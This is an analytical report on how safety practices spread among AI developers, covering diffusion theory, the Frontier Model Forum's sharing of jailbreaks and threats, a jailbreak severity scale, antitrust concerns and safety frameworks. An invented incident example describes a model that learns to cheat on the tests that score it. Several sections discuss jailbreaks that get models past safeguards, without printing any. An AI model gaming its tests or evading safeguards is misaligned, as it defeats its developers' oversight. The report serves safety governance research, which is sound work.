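# How safety practices spread among AI developers through shared forums

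## The question, and how a practice passes from one organisation to another

AI developers, the companies that train AI models, each develop their own safety practices, including how they test a model for dangerous abilities before release, who may stop a training run, and what they do after something goes wrong. Some practices work better than others, and developers can compare them in forums. A forum here means any standing arrangement through which separate organisations exchange knowledge about safety, whether by meetings, calls, working groups or a shared database. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models.

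Whether forums change what developers do is an open question. Staff at one company may hear of a good routine at another, praise it, even write it into policy, and go on working as before. Perhaps a company changes its daily work only when someone is paid to help it change, or when an outsider can penalise it for not changing. Researchers have studied the spread of new practices, which they call diffusion, for far longer among farmers, doctors and businesses than among AI developers, and much of the useful evidence comes from those groups.

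### One procedure, two companies

In an invented example, Company A has a working procedure for reviewing incidents during model training. When a run goes wrong (say the model has learnt to cheat on the tests that score it), an engineer who did not work on the run has two days to write up what happened. A small group then looks for the cause, gives every fix an owner and a due date, and keeps the run paused until the urgent fixes are in. Company B has no such procedure, and its engineers patch the fault and restart the run. Company B's head of safety hears Company A describe its procedure at a forum meeting and likes it.

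For the procedure to change organisation B's daily work, B has to learn of it, decide to use it, adapt it, carry it out and keep it up. These steps are close to the stages that the sociologist Everett Rogers set out in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983): knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation.

Forums are best at helping developers learn from one another, but this doesn't happen automatically, because a developer's engineers can attend every meeting and still leave out the embarrassing parts. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scheme in which developers would tell one another about incidents, near misses and internal review processes, including when those processes failed. Only developers that contribute information would receive any. The paper also lists reasons a company might keep quiet: it could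 give away commercial secrets, damage its reputation, expose itself to lawsuits, or find that its competitors had disclosed nothing.

People who were not at the forum decide whether B pauses its runs. Pausing leaves expensive chips idle, so B's head of training has to agree, and perhaps its chief executive. The forum has some influence on their decision. Greenhalgh, Robert and colleagues (2004), in *Diffusion of Innovations in Service Organizations*, found strong evidence that organisations consider whether enough comparable organisations have adopted a practice or plan to. Until a practice counts as normal, the same networks can also discourage organisations from adopting it if they see no advantage in it. If B's head of training learns from the forum that only A pauses its runs, he has a new argument for refusing.

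Next, B has to adapt A's procedure, which will not fit B as it stands. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe a complex practice as having a "hard core", the parts it needs to remain the same practice, and a "soft periphery" of structures and systems around it. In A's procedure, the hard core might be the independent write-up and the named owner for each fix, and the periphery might be the two-day limit and the software. B is smaller and may have no spare engineer who did not work on the run. A phone call to A would help. But under the scheme of Kolt and colleagues, an incident report to other developers would omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing resources and data, for good commercial reasons. B may need some of those details to adapt the procedure.

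Carrying out a practice takes staff hours and the authority to hold up a run that is already late. A platform alone, meaning a forum that supplies information and contact but no staff to help members act on it, can provide neither. Keeping the practice up is harder to see from outside. For example, the head of safety changes jobs, six months pass without incident, and the reviews shrink to a form that somebody fills in afterwards. A forum can help a little if members regularly show each other their figures. Research offers little guidance on this step. Of the more than 200 empirical studies that Greenhalgh and colleagues covered, only one was designed in advance to track how people abandon a practice after taking it up.

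Some invented numbers show why it matters which step gets the help. Suppose that 90% of companies like B learn of the procedure, that 60% of those decide to use it, that 50% of those carry it out (adapting included), and that 70% of those keep it up. The share that ends up with a lasting procedure is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.189,

or about 19%. Perfect awareness, 1 in place of 0.9, lifts this to 21%. Raising "carry it out" from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts it to 30%. An improvement at any step multiplies the total by the new figure divided by the old one, so a step that nearly everyone already passes has little left to give. With other numbers the advice flips. If only 30% of companies had heard of the procedure, adoption would stand at about 6%, and perfect awareness would more than triple it.

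The multiplication assumes that each percentage counts only companies that passed the step before, that the steps come in a fixed order, and that help at one step does not change the other percentages. The last assumption is doubtful here because a forum that raises awareness might also persuade companies to go ahead. If meetings raised awareness to 100% and the share deciding to go ahead from 60% to 90%, adoption would reach 31.5%, slightly more than it did with help carrying out the practice. The fixed order is also doubtful. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that organisations mostly move back and forth between starting, developing and implementing, with setbacks on the way. *Understanding uptake of continuous quality improvement in Indigenous primary health care*, a multi-site case study that used their framework, likewise reports change that was often reactive and not always predictable.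 The calculation therefore helps distinguish the steps but does not forecast adoption.

### Three rival claims

The platform claim is that developers that hear of a good practice from their peers will adopt it without further help. If this is right, forum members should adopt more good practices than similar companies outside the forum, members that attend more should adopt more, and paying somebody to help members adopt them should add little.

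According to the facilitator claim, most organisations will not adopt a demanding practice unless somebody has the job of helping them put it in place. If so, organisations that only belong to a platform should know more than outsiders but act much the same. If half the members also have a helper, that half should adopt more practices than the rest, even though all of them heard the same talks. The gap should be widest for practices that need a lot of adapting, and narrow for those that a company can copy from a written description.

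According to the enforcement claim, companies adopt the practices that outsiders will inspect or will penalise them for failing to follow. If so, adoption should rise around inspections and deadlines, concentrate on the parts of a practice that an inspector can see, and stay low in forums and coaching programmes that have no outside check.

More than one of these can hold, since a company may need both a push to adopt a practice and help carrying it out. Telling them apart requires evidence from programmes that differ in one ingredient at a time, and so a clear distinction between four roles. A trainer teaches B's engineers to write an incident review, then leaves. A facilitator stays to help B use it. She shortens A's form to fit B's logs, finds a substitute for the missing independent engineer, and comes back after the first review has gone badly. Health researchers have built a theory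 around this role. An assessor reads ten of B's incident files and judges whether B follows the procedure, but has no duty to help B improve. An enforcer can attach a penalty to that verdict, such as a fine or expulsion from the forum.

One person often does two of these jobs. If visitors to a company both grade and coach it, and the company improves, the improvement supports the facilitator claim and the enforcement claim equally well.

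### What the theory adds

Rogers observes that many fields have a wide gap between what people know and what they put into use. In his first example, a health service with a reputation for efficiency ran a campaign to persuade Peruvian villagers to boil their drinking water, but the campaign failed. He names five attributes that affect how fast a new practice spreads. It spreads faster if it has a clear advantage over what people do already (relative advantage), if it fits their values and needs (compatibility), if it is simple, if they can try it on a small scale (trialability), and if they can see its results (observability).

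A's procedure does well on some of these attributes and poorly on others. B could try it on a single run. But its main benefit is preventing an accident, and nobody can see an accident that didn't happen, while everyone can see the idle chips. Many safety practices have the same problem. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that a practice generally gets no further if users see no relative advantage in it, and that even a clear advantage does not guarantee wide adoption. They also warn against treating the attributes as fixed, since what is easy for one organisation may be very hard for another.

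In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) examine why some organisations find it harder than others to learn from outside. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, and argue that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. Research and development therefore produces new knowledge and also makes a firm better at using other people's. Brief exposure to new knowledge is not enough. A single well-informed "gatekeeper" who follows the outside world and translates for colleagues is not enough either, because the colleagues need some background of their own. B's head of safety is such a gatekeeper when she returns from the forum with her notes.

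This looks bad for the platform claim, but it may also support it. Large AI developers do a great deal of their own research, so they may be able to use a tip from a peer that a small clinic could not. On the other hand, Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can gain the capacity it lacks just by hiring staff or consultants, since much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the firm and people acquire it only by working there. An outside facilitator therefore starts at a disadvantage. Their argument is about commercial innovation, so applying it to safety procedures, which may earn a firm nothing, is an inference.

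Greenhalgh and colleagues reviewed 495 sources, including 213 empirical studies, for the UK Department of Health. They distinguish diffusion (passive spread) from dissemination (planned persuasion) and implementation (planned efforts to make a practice part of an organisation's mainstream work). They also arrange theories of spread along a line from "let it happen" through "help it happen" to "make it happen". At the "let" end, spread is unpredictable and self-organising; in the middle, people negotiate, influence and enable it; and at the "make" end, managers plan and regulate it. The three claims do not fit neatly on this line. A forum that only hosts meetings is near "let it happen", but one that lobbies its members for a common standard is helping, and "make it happen" includes orderly management as well as penalties.

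The reviewers' findings partly support both rival claims. Formal schemes for sharing ideas between health organisations were "sometimes but not always effective", often expensive, and hard to evaluate. Factors associated with success included the teams' motivation, the quality of facilitation, support while teams put the change in place, and dedicated, continuing funding. Outside mandates raised an organisation's motivation to adopt a practice but not its capacity to do so. In the example above, a mandate would help with "decide" but not with "carry it out". These findings favour the facilitator claim only slightly, because the reviewers graded the evidence on success factors and mandates as only moderate, and they concede that another team would have picked different studies and might have built a different model.

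### Measuring adoption, and the need for a comparison

An organisation has adopted a practice when it carries out that practice in daily work. Knowing of it, endorsing it or writing it into policy is not enough. A later edition of Rogers's book, as quoted in a reference article from the research database company EBSCO, is similarly strict and defines adoption as "full use of an innovation as the best course of action available".

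Researchers often accept weaker evidence. The easiest methods are to ask B whether it has the procedure or to read its policies, but both reveal intentions more reliably than conduct. Rogers complained that diffusion researchers had paid more attention to the decision to adopt than to what happened afterwards. A stricter researcher would sample training incidents from B's logs and count how many got an independent write-up within two days and had their fixes finished on time. Counting the incidents themselves can mislead, because a company that starts to take reviews seriously may also start to record more incidents.

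Even a good measure cannot show on its own what caused a change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 companies join a forum and the share with a working review procedure rises from 30% to 60% in two years. Among 20 similar companies outside the forum, the share rises from 30% to 50% over the same period. Twenty of the 30 percentage points are then background trend, meaning change that would have happened anyway, for instance because a public accident had frightened the whole industry. The forum itself contributed about ten points. That estimate may be too high if the companies that joined were keener from the start, or too low if the outsiders picked up the procedure second-hand from members.

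A cluster randomised trial deals with the problem of keenness by randomly assigning whole organisations to conditions, since B cannot run an incident procedure for half of its engineers and hide it from the rest. The drawback is a smaller sample. For a company-wide procedure, twenty companies with 50 engineers each provide effectively only 20 independent cases, not 1,000, because people in the same company share managers and rules.

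Greenhalgh and colleagues have a deeper objection to such experiments. They argue that researchers who control for local circumstances remove what decides whether a practice takes hold, and would learn more by asking why a programme succeeded in one setting and failed in another. This is a fair criticism of trials that report a single average, but it does not justify studies that only compare before with after, because those cannot separate a programme's effect from the background trend. Frontier developers, the ones that train the most capable models, are too few for a trial of useful size, so the controlled evidence has to come from fields with many clinics, hospitals or firms to assign.

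## What the AI developers' own forums do

The Frontier Model Forum is the main forum for frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and those six were still its only members in May 2026. It is a non-profit and does not lobby. According to its *Our mission*, its tasks are to identify best practices and support standards, advance the science of AI safety, and help industry, governments, universities and civil society share information. Members' fees fund it, their representatives sit on its board, and Chris Meserole is its executive director.

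The same page gives no budget or staff numbers. The founders announced more than $10 million for an AI Safety Fund in October 2023, but that money is for research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the Forum employs anyone who could spend a month at a member company helping it change a procedure. Its public work consists of expert discussions, publications, research grants and information exchange, so it is close to being only a platform.

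To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Few companies qualify, and most of those in the United States already belong. In July 2026, TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum. A test of the platform claim would therefore have almost no non-members to compare with members.

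The annual report lists four workstreams: biology, cybersecurity, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The Forum has since added a fifth, on nuclear risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports released by the end of July 2026. For the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), for example, experts from the member firms discussed which cyber capabilities should count as thresholds, how to test for them and how to manage the risk, and the report sets out the "emerging industry consensus". Such guidance may change what members do, but it may equally describe what they were already doing, so a match between the guidance and members' conduct is weak evidence that the guidance had any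 effect.

### How a weakness travels from one developer to another

In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information that they would not publish. The first is vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (unusual prompts that get a model past its safeguards). The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who is behind them. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons or acting without human control.

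Suppose that testers at Company A, a member of the Frontier Model Forum, find a jailbreak that may also work on Company B's model. The Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lets us partly reconstruct what happens next. A checks that the finding fits one of the three categories covered by the members' information-sharing agreement. A then decides whether to share it, because the agreement permits sharing and the Forum's description includes no obligation to share any given item. If A goes ahead, the finding passes through legal and technical channels that the Forum built to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. At B, it should reach the teams that build defences against that kind of risk. B may use it only for nine listed purposes related to safety and security, such as improving safeguards, designing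 evaluations, preparing for incidents and writing internal policy. B may not use it to make its product more attractive to customers.

The Forum has not published what happens after that. Its brief leaves open who at A makes the decision, whether all five other members receive the finding or only some, how long it takes, whether B has to reply, and whether anyone later asks B if it fixed the problem. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, wrote that there were "very few public details" about how the sharing works. The Forum has since explained what members may share and what they may do with it, but not how often they act on it.

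A jailbreak is also much easier to pass on than a working procedure. B's engineers can add A's finding to their tests the same afternoon without pausing a training run. Even if the Forum's channel works perfectly for sharing jailbreaks, it may do little to spread a demanding routine such as A's incident reviews.

### What the Forum reports about its results

The Frontier Model Forum first reported on the sharing in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said that members had "successfully shared" information in the categories covered, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for handling "dual-use" prompts, which could come equally well from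 a defender or an attacker.

Three months later, the May brief made the stronger claim that sharing had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The Forum gave no example of an improvement in either document. It also didn't say how many items members had shared, how many of the six had contributed, or how many recipients had changed a safeguard as a result. No outsider appears to have checked the Forum's claims.

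Secrecy explains part of this, since a jailbreak that still works should not be in a public report. But publishing totals would not help an attacker. For example, with invented figures, the Forum could report that five members contributed 40 items in a year, that recipients tested 35 of them against their own models, and that 20 led to a changed safeguard within a month. Those figures would show how often companies acted on the items they received, but not how many of the changes were due to the sharing, since companies also look for jailbreaks themselves and would have found some of the 20 anyway.

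Outside testing gives a rough idea of how far members' safeguards have converged. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tested four leading models and reported in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) that those of Anthropic and OpenAI withstood publicly documented attack techniques far better than those of Google and xAI. Google helped found the Forum and xAI is not a member, so membership did not correspond to strength in this test. Four models are far too few to settle the question, and a company may know about a weakness but have decided to fix it later. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the platform claim.

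Most of the May brief is about the boundaries between three activities that people tend to confuse. Information sharing is continuous and goes in several directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, usually because a law requires it, after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is the work of containing the damage. The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep them separate because companies will share less if telling a rival about a near miss can trigger a duty to tell a regulator. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum stated that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

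This argument has some merit. Near misses are common and informative, and companies would probably record fewer of them if a rule made each one a legal event. But an industry body also has an obvious interest in narrow definitions of what its members must report, and the brief warns at length about overly broad definitions without offering data on whether reporting duties have discouraged sharing. If the enforcement claim is right, the separation has a drawback, because nobody can make companies act on what they hear in the channel where they speak most freely.

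According to the brief, the authorities that would receive reports need named staff, clear procedures and preparation to act on them, as well as a system for receiving them. The same reasoning applies to a developer that receives a warning from another developer.

### A common scale for rating jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is the clearest example so far of the Forum trying to produce a common standard, and parts of the scale's history are public.

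In June 2026 the US government briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* traces the withdrawal to an alleged narrow jailbreak. When the model came back, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and complained that there was no agreed framework for telling a government how serious a jailbreak was. It had worked on the draft with partners in its Glasswing programme. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among these partners, and all three belong to the Forum. But Anthropic did not mention the Forum in its post, and the Forum's scale appeared about four months later.

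The Forum's version scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four dimensions. Tom's Hardware describes the scoring in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| Dimension | Zero means | Three means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools offer | The model performs about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
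| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model throughout | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The first two dimensions measure severity and the other two measure likelihood, and the scores add up to a rating between low and critical. Capability gain matters most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Even a jailbreak that is widely known and easy for novices to use matters little on this scale if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. A jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, but it is left to ordinary security procedures.

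Anthropic's draft also has four dimensions, nearly the same ones under different names. Scoring stops if the capability gain is zero. Otherwise the four scores determine a level, which reviewers may raise at their discretion but not lower. Both scales measure gain against whatever tools exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. It assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

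Tom's Hardware found the two documents "strikingly similar" and guessed, without confirmation, that Anthropic contributed to the second. If the guess is right, one company's draft became an industry proposal within months, and the Forum is good at getting rivals to agree on wording, though they have not yet agreed to use the proposal. The Forum calls Version 1.0 preliminary, is taking comments until 21 December 2026, and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

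The scale should be easy to adopt, since a company can copy it from a written description. It could also ease the secrecy problem. If company A tells company B that a jailbreak is rated critical, and B trusts the rating, B knows how urgently to act before A has revealed much. This depends on both companies giving the same jailbreak the same score, which researchers could test by giving both the same cases. A separate question, and the one that matters for adoption, is whether a critical rating makes anyone fix the problem sooner.

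### Rivalry, secrecy and antitrust law

Members of the Frontier Model Forum compete for the same customers and engineers. When one tells the others about a weakness it has found and fixed, they benefit without doing the work. Kolt and colleagues propose excluding companies that contribute nothing, but the Forum describes no such rule. Companies also have a reason to share, because a rival's public accident can hurt them if regulators and customers blame the whole industry. The Forum warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive ground.

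This difficulty should not apply to information about distillation without permission, because the members have a common commercial opponent. In distillation, a developer trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to exchange information about Chinese developers that do this without permission. The Forum had published an issue brief on the subject in February. OpenAI confirmed that it was sharing information, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. According to an unnamed source, US officials estimate that the practice costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit.

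The companies also present copying as a safety issue, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But they clearly have a financial interest in stopping it, so this case is weak evidence of whether they would share information that only makes the public safer. Even with that interest, people familiar with the arrangement told reporters, the companies shared little because they were unsure what antitrust law permitted.

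Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from colluding against their customers. Felstead reviews four ways in which safety cooperation might look like collusion: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up a market, and exchanging commercially sensitive information. In the invented example, few people would object if A told B how it reviews incidents. But if A and B agreed that both would halt training after a serious incident, their safety agreement would also limit what two competitors produce.

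The companies can apparently do without a legal waiver for narrow purposes, because the Forum reports that its existing channels let members share information while complying with the law. In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, Anthropic asked not for a waiver but for official guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law already allows. Felstead would consider both guidance and new legislation that legally protects responsible collaboration. He notes that until 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission held in joint guidelines that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that consumers can benefit.

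These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different acts. Warning other companies about a jailbreak carries little legal risk, while jointly deciding to delay products carries considerable risk. Those who want clearer law on model copying are concerned with something in between. There is still disagreement over how much the fear of antitrust law explains companies' reluctance to share. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can deter companies even where the law is on their side. That is plausible, but a company that doesn't want to help its rivals also has reason to cite the law, and outsiders can't tell which motive is at work. Official guidance would help distinguish the two, because sharing should rise soon after the guidance appears if the law was the obstacle. A broad waiver would be less precise, since it could also protect agreements that help the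 companies but harm their customers.

### Direct cooperation between laboratories

Felstead prefers that developers work with one another directly, though he sees this as complementary to the Forum. He considers the Forum useful for high-level principles, joint policy statements and some information sharing, but he argues that direct relationships allow deeper collaboration, binding commitments and a "hands-on exchange of technical expertise and resources".

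He lists many possible arrangements. Companies could test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a pilot exercise in 2025. They could also share information about incidents and near misses, lend computing power for safety work, build models together purely for testing, set technical standards, or agree in advance to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. Several of these go well beyond what a platform provides. If one company's engineers spend two weeks with another's, they can see why a procedure doesn't fit and help change it, much as a facilitator would, although they work for a competitor.

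The argument rests on reasoning about incentives, with very little evidence of results so far. Mutual testing can uncover problems that a company's own staff have missed, but the company still has to act on the findings. Direct deals also have drawbacks that a forum avoids. Two companies can help each other and leave the other four no better off. One company may have to show the other's engineers the details of its training methods that it most wants to keep secret. The most promising arrangements for safety, such as a binding agreement to pause, also most resemble a restriction of output. Felstead's case for direct cooperation is therefore tied to his case for clearer law.

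### The White House Accord and the planned Standards Authority

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. One clause commits them to meet regularly on best practices, which adds a second forum alongside the Frontier Model Forum. The list includes xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, which do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and omits Amazon and Microsoft, which do.

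*Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) lists the Accord among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House set a deadline of 31 December for another part of the Accord, the hiring of outside auditors. Officials can easily see when a company has no auditor, but it is much harder for them to see when six companies have met on schedule without anyone raising an awkward problem.

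In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute announced plans in October 2026 to work out best practice with developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it does not wish to impose requirements. Unlike a body that only hosts meetings, it has technical staff who have spent three years testing frontier models. If they go on to help individual companies put the practices in place, the institute will have come closer to being a facilitator than the Forum has.

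The most ambitious plan is for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He modelled his proposed body on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. It would have the US government's backing, get most of its money from AI companies, and answer to a board made up mostly of independent experts. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

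In mid-September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Nobody had specified what enforcement powers the body would have. In early December 2026 the body was still being planned, according to confirmed reports. A news aggregator has carried an unconfirmed claim that it has formally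 launched.

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article by 李 for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest summary of the plan. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit independent auditors, and specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The last task is new, since the Frontier Model Forum produces guidance and leaves its members to apply it, whereas the Authority would help define what counts as having applied it. Whether it would run tests itself is undecided, as is its relationship to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that already tests models.

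Its critics fear that it will favour the companies that set it up. Those companies can afford elaborate tests and would help to choose them, while smaller competitors would have to meet standards designed around the larger companies' products. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said that the dispute was over who writes the rules. His company competes with those laboratories, so both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Hassabis tried to meet part of this objection by exempting start-ups and academic systems and by giving open-source developers a place in the governance of his proposed body. Under the later plan, Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first round of evaluations, which spares them the cost for now. They could also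 be left with no say in standards that will bind them once their models become capable enough, though the rules on membership are not yet settled.

According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum thought another organisation might not solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new institution.

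## How safety frameworks spread among AI companies

No AI developer had published a safety framework before September 2023, and twelve had by December 2025. The documents are public and dated, so anyone can check who published first, what later companies copied, and which explanations for the spread fit the order of events.

### From one framework to twelve

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the policy's online version history (Anthropic, 2026). The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse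 of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its own framework on 17 May 2024, which Dragan, King and Dafoe announced in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (2024).

Four days later, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they promised to publish safety frameworks. Four more companies signed later. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks that month. Google DeepMind issued the second version of its framework on 4 February, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

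By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework: the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (counting Google DeepMind as Google), plus Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

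The early frameworks have since changed substantially. OpenAI issued the second version of its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind issued the third version of its own that September. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026.

### What later companies copied and what they changed

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements, most of which were already present in the earliest policies.

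| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on models in use | 12 |
| Some form of oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

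Promising to update a policy demands little of a company, and all twelve did so. Four made no promise about when they would halt development, a step that could put a company behind its competitors. The counts record only whether an element appears, so a firm commitment and a vague intention count the same.

Google DeepMind may have copied one number in its first framework from Anthropic. According to *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, the framework called for tests frequent enough to leave a safety buffer of six times "effective compute" (training computing power, adjusted for better methods). Anthropic's first policy also had a sixfold buffer, but Anthropic had trouble meeting that requirement. In October 2024 it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not predict it with confidence.

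Companies changed the list of dangers more freely. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. G42 covers only cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Meta covers only those and chemical weapons. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. It left out self-replicating AI because it considered research on the danger immature.

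Even the early adopters' frameworks came to differ in the risks they cover. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, released five months later, covers harmful manipulation.

### Which causes fit the dates

Imitation is the explanation with the most direct evidence. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its framework, it claimed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. Google DeepMind took eight months, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in taking credit. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, also conclude that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Imitation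 does not explain why Mistral and Zhipu, which could read the same documents, published no framework.

The Frontier Model Forum was founded two months before Anthropic published its policy, so its founding members may have discussed the idea there in private. Its technical reports on frameworks came out after the Seoul summit, too late to have influenced the first three frameworks. All six members published a framework, compared with six of the 14 other Seoul signatories. This difference gives only limited support to the platform claim, because three of the six members wrote those first frameworks without the reports.

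The other nine frameworks all came after the Seoul pledge, several of them close to its deadline, so the pledge is the explanation that best fits their timing. It may also have influenced Google DeepMind's earlier framework. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the framework at the summit the following week. However, the pledge had no penalty, and eight signatories did not fully keep it.

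Some companies could also get help with their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* offers sample frameworks and conversations to any laboratory considering its own, though it doesn't list which ones accepted. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, helped G42 write its framework. This help is close to what the facilitator claim describes, at least for writing the document.

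Staff who changed employers could also have carried the idea. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, as Firstpost notes, so people at the two companies had worked together before either had a framework. Nobody has documented anyone taking a draft or method from one company to another.

Law is the explanation whose timing is easiest to check. According to Tam, California's transparency act took effect in January 2026, after all twelve companies had published their frameworks. The act therefore can't have compelled the first publications, though some companies may have written theirs with future laws in mind, especially in Europe. At first, the frameworks influenced the laws. Anthropic and writers at GovAI both describe the voluntary frameworks as a basis for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

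Laws now affect companies' safety frameworks. California requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is still unclear what would count as one. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, so some companies may have frameworks that do not appear on the public lists. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

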